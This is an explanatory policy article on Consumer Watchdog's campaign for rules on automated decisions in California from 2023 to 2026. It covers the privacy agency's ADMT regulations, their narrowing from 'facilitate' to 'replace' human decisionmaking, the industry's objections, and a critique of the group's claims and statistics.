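# Consumer Watchdog and California's rules on automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

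## Who is Consumer Watchdog, and how can California regulate automated decisions?

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit advocacy group in Los Angeles. Since 2023 it has pressed California to regulate automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks or recommends to make or help make decisions about people. Employers use them to sort job applicants, and lenders to approve or refuse loans. The group wants businesses to tell people when software is used in these kinds of decisions, and to let them refuse its use. In Sacramento, both the state Legislature and the California Privacy Protection Agency (here, the privacy agency) can create such rights. The group has written far more about the agency's rules than about the Legislature's bills.

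### An insurance group that took up privacy

The consumer lawyer Harvey Rosenfield founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985. He later wrote Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that requires California insurers to get state approval before changing their rates, and led the campaign for it. Opponents spent more than $80 million, according to the group's summary of its legal work (Consumer Watchdog, 2026). Insurance is still the group's main focus. It sums up its methods on its *About Us* page as "Expose. Confront. Change." In practice, it publishes investigative reports, files lawsuits, runs ballot campaigns and often appears before regulators.

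Some of its money comes from those appearances, because Proposition 103 lets outside groups intervene in rate cases and collect fees for the work. Insurers pay the fees and pass the cost on to customers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions*. In a sworn filing with the state's insurance department, Consumer Watchdog (2024) attributed 42 percent of its funding over the previous two years to attorney and intervenor fees, 35 percent to grants and just under 20 percent to individuals. Three funders (the Sustainable Markets Foundation, the Schmidt Family Foundation's 11th Hour Project and the Tides Foundation) gave about $1.86 million of the $2.16 million in foundation grants it listed. It reported no corporate or government grants. It keeps its donors' names confidential, though it stated that no individual gave as much as 5 percent of its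 annual budget. The group is small, with revenue of $3.43 million for 2023 according to ProPublica, which publishes nonprofits' tax filings.

Insurers argue that the fees give Consumer Watchdog a reason to fight every rate filing. In 2025 the group received $1,467,435, about 97 percent of the intervenor fees awarded that year, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Total Compensation Awarded to Intervenor* (2026). The group told the Insurance Journal (2026) that its 2025 payments covered work going back to 2021, including 14 cases in which the insurance commissioner had delayed payment. It also estimates that its interventions have saved policyholders more than $6 billion since 2002. The fees come from insurance cases, so the insurers' complaint does not directly apply to the group's work on automated decisions.

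The group took up privacy later and spends less time on it. It sued the video-conferencing company Zoom for allegedly overstating the security of its calls, and settled in 2021. It also won a settlement for people with HIV after a public health agency and several health care organizations disclosed their medical information.

Justin Kloczko writes nearly all of Consumer Watchdog's material on automated decisions. He worked in newspapers before joining the group. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Justin Kloczko* page, his reporting on corruption in Los Angeles city government led to criminal prosecutions. He also covers energy, insurance and surveillance pricing, which is charging people different prices based on their personal data. In 2023 he wrote *Unseen Hand*, a report on discrimination by automated systems, and the group told the privacy agency in a letter which rules it wanted.

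### A score and a signature

Suppose a woman applies for a job in the payroll office of a large retail chain. The chain has bought software that compares each résumé with those of its past hires and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. She gets 41, and the software marks her "not recommended". A manager approves the list, and the chain sends her a rejection.

The company that built the software is the developer, and the retail chain, which uses it to make decisions about people, is the deployer. Under the bills, her rejection is a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to areas such as work, housing, credit or health care. The privacy agency's equivalent term is "significant decision", which has its own, shorter list of areas. The agency calls the software automated decisionmaking technology, or ADMT.

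Her 41 may or may not be a fair reading of her résumé. *AB 2930* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, described a hiring system that Amazon had developed using ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The system excluded women, and Amazon abandoned it in 2015. This is called algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system contributes to unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of people with a protected characteristic. The committee also called the use of such tools "in many cases, a good thing", and cited software that had helped radiologists find more breast cancers.

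Lawmakers and regulators can choose from several remedies. An access right would let the applicant learn how the software arrived at 41. An opt-out right would let her refuse the score and have the chain judge her application another way. Other remedies require companies to act without a request from her. The earlier bills required an impact assessment, a written evaluation of a system's purpose, its data and its risk of discrimination. The agency's version is a risk assessment, in which a business weighs the privacy risks of what it does with personal data.

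### Two routes to a rule

A bill has to survive a long series of votes. The policy committees responsible for its subject hear it first; AB 2930, for instance, went to the Assembly's privacy committee and then its judiciary committee. A bill that would cost the state money also needs an appropriations committee's approval. The full house then votes, the other house repeats the process, and the two must agree on a single text before the governor signs or vetoes it. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the Assembly, introduced three bills on automated decisions: AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018. Legislation is attractive because it can create new rights outright, and it can bind public bodies as well as businesses, as AB 2930 would have done.

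The privacy agency can write rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives people rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. In November 2020 voters amended the act through Proposition 24, which created the agency and gave it this power. The measure passed with 56 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

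The agency's staff write a draft, and its board discusses it in public. A formal notice then opens a comment period of at least 45 days. If the agency makes substantial changes, it must take comments for at least 15 more days. It answers the comments in writing, and the board votes. The Office of Administrative Law, a state office, then checks whether the agency has stayed within its legal authority and followed the required procedure. The rules on ADMT passed that check in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* page.

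Legislators do not vote on any of this, and the governor cannot veto it. Elected officials do control who sits on the board. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Proposition 24, formally *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), bars members from taking instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them can remove them at will.

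The measure addresses automated decisions in a single sentence of about fifty words. It requires the agency to write rules "governing access and opt-out rights" where businesses use ADMT, which includes profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior. A business responding to an access request must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. The sentence does not define ADMT, list the decisions covered or make any exceptions.

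Business groups doubted that so little text could support much regulation. In *California Privacy Agency Faces Lobbying in Writing AI Rules* (2023), the Bloomberg Law reporter Titus Wu described the argument of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA said the CCPA spells out a right to stop the sale of personal information but only "obliquely references" rights over automated decisions, so an agency that created those rights by regulation would be exercising "an unconstitutional delegation of authority". CTIA had a point about the drafting, because Proposition 24 has a whole section on opting out of the sale or sharing of data but none on automated decisions. Consumer groups replied that the text plainly refers to access and opt-out rights. Their reply also has merit, because CTIA's reading implies that voters told the agency to govern rights that do not exist.

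The California Chamber of Commerce made a narrower objection. CalChamber (2025) accepted that the agency could clarify how access and opt-out rights apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but argued that bias, explainability and the training of models were matters of general AI policy that elected representatives should decide.

Consumer Watchdog had its own reasons to favor the agency. When it endorsed Proposition 24 in August 2020, it stressed that the Legislature could amend the law only in ways that further its purposes. The group's lawyers had used a similar clause in Proposition 103, an insurance measure, to persuade courts to strike down several legislative amendments. Consumer Watchdog also predicted that Proposition 24 would give people a right to learn the logic behind Google's ad targeting and Facebook's feed. That went further than the text, which mentions neither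 advertising nor feeds and left the agency to decide which systems counted. The limit on amendments did not guarantee such a right, because it restrains the Legislature and does not determine how broad the agency's rules must be.

Three years later, Kloczko still thought the agency should not wait for the Legislature. He told Wu that the CCPA was already law while AB 331 was only a bill, so the agency should "draft regulations strongly."

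### How much human involvement takes a decision outside the law?

By 2023 the two sides agreed that rules should mainly cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and should leave alone tools like spellcheck and GPS navigation. A job rejection is plainly significant. The payroll example is hard because of the manager's signature, since lawmakers and the agency could draw the line at very different degrees of human involvement.

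The narrowest rule covers only decisions that software makes with no person taking part, known as solely automated decisions. Trade associations asked the agency for this rule, and AB 331, as it stood when Wu wrote, limited its opt-out right to these decisions. The associations argued that a human reviewer is already a safeguard against discrimination, so further rights add cost where the danger is lowest. They also wanted California's rules to match those of other jurisdictions, such as the European Union, so that companies could comply with both at once. Privacy advocates answered that a company could escape the law by having someone approve whatever the software produced without reviewing it.

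A "controlling factor" rule also covers software that leaves the formal decision to a person but effectively determines the outcome. In April 2024, AB 2930 used this phrase for systems "specifically developed and marketed" to make consequential decisions or to be a controlling factor in them. Under that wording, what the developer built the product to do matters, as well as how the manager used it. A "substantial factor" rule is easier to meet. In California injury law, the phrase means a contribution that is more than remote or trivial. Under that meaning, the rule would cover a score that carried real weight in a decision, even if it did not determine the outcome.

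The broadest rule covers any system that assists a person. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) defined ADMT to include systems that "facilitate human decisionmaking", which covers the payroll software no matter what the manager does. Despite this broad definition, the draft let people opt out only of particular uses, such as significant decisions and the profiling of workers, and it allowed exceptions. For example, a service that had to screen thousands of résumés for a same-day job could argue that doing the work without ADMT would be futile.

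The table applies the ordinary meaning of each phrase to two versions of the payroll example. A statute or regulation could define any of these phrases more narrowly.

| The rule covers software that... | The manager approves the list unread | The manager interviews the applicant and weighs the score with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| decides alone (solely automated) | Outside the rule, read literally | Outside |
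| is a controlling factor | Covered | Probably outside |
| is a substantial factor | Covered | Covered if the score carried real weight |
| assists a person | Covered | Covered |

The agency's final rules instead cover technology that will "replace or substantially replace" human decisionmaking. The law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that nominal human review would not be enough to avoid the rules.

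A rule for solely automated decisions is easy to apply, but an employer may be able to avoid it by having one person sign off. The two "factor" rules are harder to avoid, but somebody has to establish how much the score mattered. The employer has the evidence for that, such as how long the manager had the file open and how often managers overrule the software, while the rejected applicant has none. A rule for any system that assists a person removes the need to prove this, but it treats careful and careless managers alike and gives the employer no credit for putting a person in charge.

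Another dispute was over which step counts as the decision. Business groups wanted explanations and opt-outs to apply only to the final one. Dylan Hoffman of the trade association TechNet gave the example of a loan application that passes through several automated checks for fraud and other risks. He argued that a review at every step would slow everything down, and that the applicant could still ask for human review at the end. But in hiring, a rule limited to the final step would leave out applicants rejected earlier. If software drops everyone who scores below 50 before the manager opens the list, no person ever looks at an application that scored 41, and the manager chooses only among the people who are left. Kloczko wanted applicants to know what was happening before any decision was made, because afterwards, he told Wu, "it's kind of too late."

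## What did Consumer Watchdog ask the privacy agency to require?

Consumer Watchdog wrote to the privacy agency in March 2023, when the agency was still collecting preliminary comments and had not yet drafted any rules on automated decisions. Trade associations and other advocates also sent comments. EPIC's *APA Comments* (2023), for example, is a joint filing by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups.

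In the letter he signed for Consumer Watchdog, Kloczko asked the agency to let people opt out of any "fully or partially automated" decision with legal or significant effects on them. The opt-out right would cover some targeted advertising but not spellcheck and similar tools. He also wanted a business to tell people when it profiles them, even if no automated decision follows, and to explain automated decisions before making them. He relied mostly on rulings by European courts and regulators, and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

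### Opting out of partly automated decisions

Kloczko presented his opt-out as a way to bring California "closer to GDPR", but his wording went further than the GDPR does. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) explains. Trade associations wanted California to use the same limit, and they were right that the text of Article 22 contains it.

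The group may have thought California's statute already included the word "partially". Its report *Unseen Hand* (2023), released with the letter, quotes the CCPA's definition of profiling twice, once as "any form of fully or partially automated processing" and once, correctly, as "any form of automated processing". But neither that definition nor Proposition 24's sentence on automated decisions contains the word "solely", so the group could have defended its request without relying on Europe.

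Kloczko's proposal was otherwise weaker than Article 22 in one way and stronger in another. European regulators treat Article 22 as a prohibition, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, so it protects people who never object, whereas an opt-out right lets a business go ahead until someone refuses. But Kloczko's wording had no exceptions, unlike Article 22, whose exceptions Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) list in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* among the issues that courts and regulators have had to settle.

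His European cases mostly show which effects count as significant. By his account, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Ola had "significantly" affected drivers by automatically fining them or reducing their fares. He added that this was "therefore" illegal, but Article 22 allows decisions with significant effects if one of its exceptions applies. France's data protection authority, CNIL, found it illegal for universities to automatically rank applicants by residence, family situation and order of preference, then make offers based on the ranking. These cases support covering pay and education. As Kloczko described them, though, software made the decisions by itself, so the industry's narrower rule would have covered them too. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about drivers, according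 to CNIL's *GDPR* page.

The Finnish case concerns a different problem, which is what criteria a company may use. A regulator found that a credit reporting company could not use age to automatically exclude people's credit applications from analysis. An opt-out would let one applicant avoid the age rule while the company kept applying it to everyone else.

A German hiring case comes closest to supporting "partially". A public body's software ranked job applicants, and the ranking was the only way to get an interview. The court found that this was an automated decision because no person had meaningfully intervened. By that reasoning, the law would still cover a decision if a manager signed a list of rejections without reading it. The ruling supports the advocates' worry about rubber-stamping, but it also suggests that a court can deal with it under a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions.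 Under Kloczko's wording, though, applicants would not have to prove that rubber-stamping had occurred.

### Profiles and intermediate steps

The Ola ruling gives stronger support to Kloczko's request on profiling. Ola had scored drivers on how likely they were to commit fraud. The court ruled that the score was a profile, so Ola had to give the drivers the personal data behind it and tell them how it had classified them. The court required this even though it did not find that Ola had based automated decisions on the score.

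Kloczko also asked for a right to object to profiling, whether or not a decision followed, but the part of the ruling he quoted is only about access. He went further in a later op-ed for the news site CalMatters, *Tech Industry Wants to Derail Data Privacy Protections Sought by California Voters*. There he wrote that job applicants should be able to stop employers from using their data to categorize them, and attributed this to the Amsterdam court. His letter describes only an order to disclose information.

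Kloczko also wanted people to be informed at the intermediate steps, which business groups opposed. People "should know, before a decision is made, what is happening", he told Wu. The German case supports him, because the software's ranking determined who could be interviewed before anyone chose whom to hire. *The Disconnect Between ‘Upstream’ Automation and Legal Protection Against Automated Decision Making* (Hildebrandt, 2022) reviews work by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale on how Article 22 applies when profiling happens in several stages.

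TechNet's warning about delays to loan applications is a stronger argument against opt-outs than against disclosure. A lender could describe all its checks in one notice at the start without delaying anyone. But if applicants could opt out of a fraud check, the people it was meant to catch would do so, and Kloczko proposed no exception for fraud detection.

He wanted the same rights to apply when a business judges someone by other people's data. His example was a credit card company that lowers a customer's limit because of how other people who live in the area and shop at the same stores repay their debts. A customer with a perfect record could not guess the reason.

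### What an explanation should contain

Kloczko asked the agency to require businesses to tell people what personal data they had processed, what the decision would mean for them, which factors went into it and how much each one affected the result. Companies told the agency that a general description of what a tool collects and how it works would be enough, because specifics would be jargon to most people. Kloczko agreed that "a bunch of metadata" would be useless, but concluded that businesses should explain themselves better. If algorithms can decide instantaneously, he told Wu, "they should instantaneously tell you how they're doing that." This does not really answer the companies' objection, because software can produce a score quickly without producing reasons that an applicant can follow.

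*Unseen Hand* contains a better answer, in a Swedish case that Kloczko left out of the letter. A bank had told customers only that its automated credit decisions used contact, identification and financial information. The Swedish regulator found this inadequate and said the bank should name the categories of data that were crucial to its scoring model and any circumstances that always led to refusal. These details are specific and can be given without mathematics. The regulator did not ask for the weight of each factor, so Kloczko's request went further here too. European guidelines that the report quotes likewise require enough information to understand the reasons for a decision, but not "disclosure of the full algorithm".

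In the Italian case, a company had given people a "reputational rating" based on information they uploaded. By Kloczko's account, Italy's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that uploading the data did not amount to permission to score it, and that the company still had to disclose the logic of the score. VentureBeat similarly concluded from the Future of Privacy Forum's cases that consent is not enough when people do not know the logic behind a system. Both are reasons to explain a system early, while people can still refuse. Proposition 24's reference to the "likely outcome" of a process also supports early explanation.

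But an early explanation can only be general. Before the payroll software scores an application, the employer can tell the applicant that experience counts for more than education, but not which of the two brought her score down to 41. She would also need an explanation after the decision, but the letter asks only for the earlier one.

### Advertising and everyday tools

Kloczko accepted that marketing would not usually have significant effects. He made an exception for cases where a person in debt sees advertisements for high-interest loans because of those debts, takes one out and ends up owing more. He wanted people to know why they were seeing such an advertisement and to be able to opt out. He cited no European ruling on this.

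The example shows that the line would be hard to apply, because the harm depends on what the person does after seeing the advertisement, but the advertiser has to offer the opt-out beforehand. A rule could instead name certain products, such as payday loans, or ban targeting by financial distress, but Kloczko suggested neither. *Unseen Hand* is less careful than the letter, since it asks that consumers know why they are seeing "an ad", not just an ad with significant effects.

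Consumer Watchdog's press release *How New CA Privacy Regulations Can Be Drawn to Stop Biased Algorithms* adds that a significant decision should have a "prolonged impact". That would exclude many trivial cases, but the letter does not include the phrase.

Under the letter's proposal, GPS, spam filters, spellcheck and social media feeds would fall outside the opt-out right because they have no legal or significant effects. In 2020, Consumer Watchdog predicted that Proposition 24 would let people learn the logic behind Facebook's feed. The two positions can be reconciled because the letter excludes feeds only from the opt-out right, and its separate request on profiling could still require a platform to disclose how it categorizes users.

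### The letter's figures

Kloczko opened by combining two statistics into what he called a "frightening scenario". One was that 80 percent of businesses used automated decision-making, which he attributed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The figure probably comes from the EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, who said that more than 80 percent of employers used AI in employment decisions, according to HR Daily Advisor's *States and Cities Limit AI Use in Employment Decision-Making*. Her remark did not cover lending, housing or other business decisions. *Unseen Hand* instead attributes the figure to "one study" and dates it to 2020, citing an American Bar Association article.

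Surveys differed widely on how many employers used automation or AI. *Testimony of Gary D. Friedman*, given to the EEOC in January 2023, cites a study in which up to 83 percent of large employers used AI in employment decisions, and a Society for Human Resource Management survey in which nearly one in four organizations used automation or AI for human resources. *Unseen Hand* also cites the lower figure, but the letter does not.

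For the second statistic, Kloczko wrote that, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), 85 percent of algorithms "throughout this decade" would give false analysis because of bias. *Unseen Hand* cites the ACLU's page *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, which did not contain that figure in April 2026. The number probably comes from the consulting firm Gartner, which predicted in 2018 that 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. If so, Kloczko turned a forecast about AI projects into a claim about algorithms in general and extended it beyond 2022. He repeated the claim in his op-ed.

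His mortgage figure comes from a study by The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology. It found that lenders were 40 to 80 percent more likely to reject applicants of color than similar white applicants. Martinez (2021) explained the method in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. The analysis used about 2.4 million applications for conventional mortgages from 2019, and a statistical model that estimated the effect of race while holding income, debt and other factors constant. Lenders were 40 percent more likely to deny Latino applicants than white ones, and 80 percent more likely to deny Black applicants.

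In the letter, this became a claim that lenders gave loans "40%-80% more times" to white people. Invented numbers show the difference:

| | White applicants | Applicants of color | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denies the loan | 10% | 18% | Applicants of color are 80% more likely to get a denial |
| Lender approves the loan | 90% | 82% | White applicants are about 10% more likely to get an approval |

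If lenders approved 90 percent of white applicants, they would have to approve only 50 percent of applicants of color for white applicants to get loans 80 percent more often. The gap in The Markup's data was much smaller. Among applicants whose debt payments were below half their income, lenders approved about 80 percent of Black applicants and about 90 percent of white applicants.

The study also could not show that software caused the disparity. The public data left out the recommendations of lenders' automated underwriting systems. Lenders can override those recommendations, so the disparity could have come from the software, the staff or both. Kloczko nevertheless wrote in the op-ed that "an algorithm denied mortgages" to high-earning Black applicants.

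Lenders objected to the study. The American Bankers Association said it lacked credit scores and credit histories, which the government does not publish. The Mortgage Bankers Association, in *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, criticized it for leaving out government-insured loans, which are meant for borrowers with lower scores and small down payments. Both omissions matter, but they may not explain the whole gap. Martinez noted that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found higher denial rates for people of color even with credit scores held constant. White applicants also obtained government-insured loans about 75 percent of the time, compared with almost 65 percent for Black applicants.

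### Whether the agency could grant any of this

CTIA argued that the CCPA creates no rights over automated decisions. If the agency had accepted that argument, it would have had to reject all of these requests, however well Kloczko supported them. The US Chamber of Commerce similarly told the agency that it had no authority to create opt-out rules. CTIA and others also warned that the agency would be on safer legal ground if it let the Legislature act first.

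Kloczko replied in the op-ed that the voters who passed Proposition 24 had been clear that they wanted more control over their data. That may answer CTIA, but it is a weaker defense of his specific requests, because voters approved no wording about partly automated decisions, the weight of each factor or loan advertisements. Opponents could accept that the rights existed and still argue that the agency was going beyond them. The dispute was still going on in February 2025, when a comment in a file compiled by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) cited the rule that a regulation is invalid if it conflicts with the statute it implements.

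## How were the privacy agency's rules narrowed, and what did Consumer Watchdog say?

The privacy agency (CPPA) first proposed to regulate software that merely helps a person decide. The rules its board adopted in July 2025 cover only decisions that software makes without meaningful human review. The agency also dropped the opt-outs it had proposed for profiling, advertising and AI training. Consumer Watchdog called the result "gutted". Kloczko, who wrote the group's criticism, was right about most of the cuts but got several details of the text wrong.

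### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The CPPA changed "facilitate" in the 2023 version to "substantially facilitate" in its March 2024 draft. The agency presented that draft at three public sessions in May 2024. Its fact sheet, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations*, described ADMT as technology that makes decisions "or that a person relies upon to make a decision", and gave résumé-screening tools as an example.

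CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), the formal proposal of November 22, 2024, kept the phrase. It defined ADMT as technology that uses personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor". The payroll applicant's score of 41 would have met that test if the manager had relied on it heavily, even after interviewing her.

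Business groups complained that the proposal would cover spreadsheets, and it would have covered some uses of them. An employer would have been using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if it ran a statistical analysis of its best managers' data in a spreadsheet and used the results to choose whom to promote. The definition would not have covered a manager's use of a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluations.

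The agency extended the comment period to February 19, 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. The board discussed the comments in April, and on May 1 it voted unanimously for a narrower text. To count as ADMT, a technology now had to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", and substantially replacing it meant using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), now in force, contains the same words.

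### What else the agency cut

Under the 2024 proposal, significant decisions included those about insurance, criminal justice (such as posting bail bonds) and essential goods (such as groceries, medicine and fuel). The final rules omit all three but keep financial services, housing, education, employment and health care.

The agency also narrowed some of the areas it kept. In the 2024 text, the definition of employment opportunities used "includes" to introduce a list of examples, such as hiring, pay and promotion. The agency changed the word to "means" in the final text, which makes the list complete, and it made the same change to the education list. The rules on assigning work now apply only to employees, so they don't cover software that assigns jobs to independent contractors. Decisions about contractors' pay are still covered.

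A larger cut affected uses of ADMT that need not lead to any decision. The 2024 proposal would have let people opt out of "extensive profiling", which meant systematic observation of workers, students, applicants or public places, and profiling for behavioral advertising. It would also have let them stop businesses from using their data to train certain ADMT, such as systems for making significant decisions or identifying people. Businesses could not have claimed any exception to the advertising and training opt-outs. The final rules contain none of these opt-outs and state that advertising is not a significant decision.

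Some of these uses still require a risk assessment. A business must do one before it systematically observes workers or students to infer things such as their performance or health. It must also do one before it draws conclusions from someone's presence at a sensitive location, such as a clinic or food pantry, or trains a facial-recognition system on personal data. Behavioral advertising no longer requires an assessment by itself, but selling or sharing personal data does.

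The agency also deleted every mention of artificial intelligence. When a commenter warned that companies might now call their systems AI and claim to be exempt, the agency replied in its *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition of ADMT, including AI. This change therefore matters less than the loss of the rights over training.

Consumer Reports objected to several less prominent changes. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, wanted the agency to restore a requirement that businesses test biometric profiling for accuracy and discrimination. They cited journalists who found that a hiring tool called Retorio scored an applicant differently when the person put on glasses or a headscarf. Consumer Reports also opposed a new exemption for trade secrets and the removal of a notice reminding people, after an adverse decision,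 that they could ask for an explanation. But it welcomed a new requirement that businesses tell people how they will make the decision if someone opts out.

### The case for narrowing

Opponents' main legal argument was that a decision made by a person is not automated, however much software informs it. They pointed out that Proposition 24 had only one sentence on automated decisions in more than 20,000 words, that the subject was not mentioned in the official voter guide, and that the term comes from European law, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They also argued that the list of significant decisions had no connection to privacy, because it covered socially important fields whether or not a decision in them exposed anyone's data. Another state agency was already writing rules on discrimination by automated systems in employment.

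This is a good argument against "substantially facilitate". It is weaker against the rights over profiling, because Proposition 24 expressly includes profiling in ADMT whether or not a decision follows. Gedye and colleagues made this point about advertising. The agency never accepted the legal argument and, by its own account, chose to narrow the rules. It told one commenter that its authority "is not limited to 'solely' automated decisionmaking". In CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), it explained that it narrowed the definitions to simplify compliance "at this time" and might revisit them later.

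The second argument was about cost. Zach Lilly of the technology trade association NetChoice warned in *NetChoice Comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency* that more than 52,000 businesses would face expensive compliance measures. According to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules*, agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90 percent of the businesses originally covered. If both estimates describe the same rules, total costs fell by 83 percent and the number of covered businesses fell by 90 percent. The average cost per covered business would then be about 1.7 times the old average, so the savings would have come from exempting businesses, not from lighter duties. The estimates don't measure how much protection people lost when those businesses were exempted.

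Opponents again asked the agency to match other jurisdictions and to leave room for the Legislature, whose bills might define the same terms differently. The agency moved closer to other jurisdictions' rules, and in its May notice (CPPA, 2025) it added Colorado's privacy rules and California's new employment rules on automated systems to the material it had relied on. The agency also argued that software acting without human involvement carries a higher risk, which is a sensible reason to regulate such software first. Privacy groups replied that people tend to defer to software even when they are supposed to check it.

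### Pressure on the board

In November 2024, before the formal proposal came out, board member Alastair Mactaggart told his colleagues that the draft went beyond the statute and that the board should focus on privacy. His objection carried particular weight because Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and helped write the law.

Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, said that businesses and their associations had submitted 90 percent of the comments on the draft before the 2024 public sessions. Legislators joined them in arguing that the agency was taking over the Legislature's role. In April 2025, nearly 30 unions, digital rights organizations and privacy groups asked the agency to continue its work on the rules.

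About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency. He urged it to carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", CalMatters reported. He also warned of "significant unintended consequences" and of costs that could threaten the state's dominance in technology, according to a Politico report quoted in *Californians Deserve Better than Newsom's 'DOGE but Better'* (Geoghegan, 2025). Newsom's power to appoint two of the five board members gave his views extra weight. But the proposal to cut the rules that he endorsed was already before the board, so his letter cannot have started the cuts.

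By then, Soltani and Vinhcent Le, who both supported stronger rules, had left. Le, the board member who led the drafting of the ADMT rules, had lost his seat. Kloczko called Le's dismissal "very questionable" but did not say who had removed him or why. The board was unanimous both times, so Le's vote alone would not have changed either result, but he might have persuaded other members to keep more of the draft.

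### Adoption and deadlines

The agency made no further substantive changes after the last comment period closed on June 2, 2025. The board adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, as EPIC (2025) reported. Industry groups and California residents criticized the decision not to change the text further, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025). The Entertainment Software Association's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), for example, had praised "significant improvements" but asked for shorter risk assessments and a promise to keep them confidential.

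The Office of Administrative Law approved the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on September 22, 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. But businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements, so the rules do not require the retail chain to tell its payroll applicant anything about her score during 2026.

Since January 1, 2026, a business has had to complete a risk assessment before starting any new activity that requires one. For activities already under way, the deadline is December 31, 2027. The first reports to the agency are due by April 1, 2028.

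### Kloczko's objections

In April 2025 CalMatters published Kloczko's commentary *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads*. He described a restaurant worker who loses lucrative weekend shifts because of scheduling software. He wrote that the board had proposed deleting protections for workers like her, along with others in criminal justice, education, essential goods and employment.

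The rules no longer cover criminal justice and essential goods, but they still cover education and employment. They also cover Kloczko's own example, under the "allocation or assignment of work for employees". If software sets a worker's shifts without human involvement, she will be entitled to a notice and an explanation. Her employer can refuse to let her opt out if it uses the software only to assign work or pay, and the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The 2024 proposal had a similar exception but required employers to evaluate the software before relying on it. Kloczko's claim is more accurate for profiling, since workers and students lost the proposed right to opt out of it.

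He wrote again on May 1, after the board's vote. The title of Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* compares the board to the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency. This time he correctly listed education and employment among the areas still covered. But he said the board had narrowed the definition to systems that "substantially facilitate" a decision. The board had just abandoned that wording, and the actual change was worse from his point of view.

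His examples in that post were also weak. He wrote that a student should be able to learn how an algorithm awards scholarships and ask for a human decision instead. The final list for education covers admissions, credentials, suspension and expulsion, but not scholarships, and the CCPA generally does not apply to public bodies or nonprofits, which would exclude many schools. His other example was an algorithm that decides whose groceries arrive first, and he was right that the new text would not cover it. The old text might have let customers opt out, but it would not have banned the practice.

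In Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, written after the July vote, Kloczko noted the change from "facilitate" to "replace". He wrote that it came after the last round of comments, but it was already in the May text, as National Law Review's *California Privacy Protection Agency Releases Updated Regulations* (2025) explained that month. The public had been able to comment on the change.

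Both posts warned that risk assessments would stay secret unless regulators asked for them, which is true of the full reports. But businesses must send the agency some summary information, mainly the number of assessments they did and the kinds of data involved. The 2024 proposal would have required an abridged version of each assessment.

It is unclear whether Consumer Watchdog filed written comments in either 2025 comment period. Neither post mentions a filing, and the agency's replies to the final round identify commenters only by number.

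### Whether a signature is enough

Kloczko worried most that a company could put a person in charge of "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day" and claim that it had made no automated decisions. In July he wrote that the opt-out now seemed to cover only decisions that "fully replace a human's judgment".

To count as human involvement under the rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, use it to make the decision, and have the authority to change that decision. A manager who approves a payroll list without reading it fails this test, so the software counts as automated decisionmaking technology. In its replies to comments, the agency added that a reviewer must devote "the necessary time and resources" and that a business "cannot self-certify out" of the rules. Some business commenters asked the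 agency to drop the review of individual results, which suggests that they also thought the rules required more than a signature.

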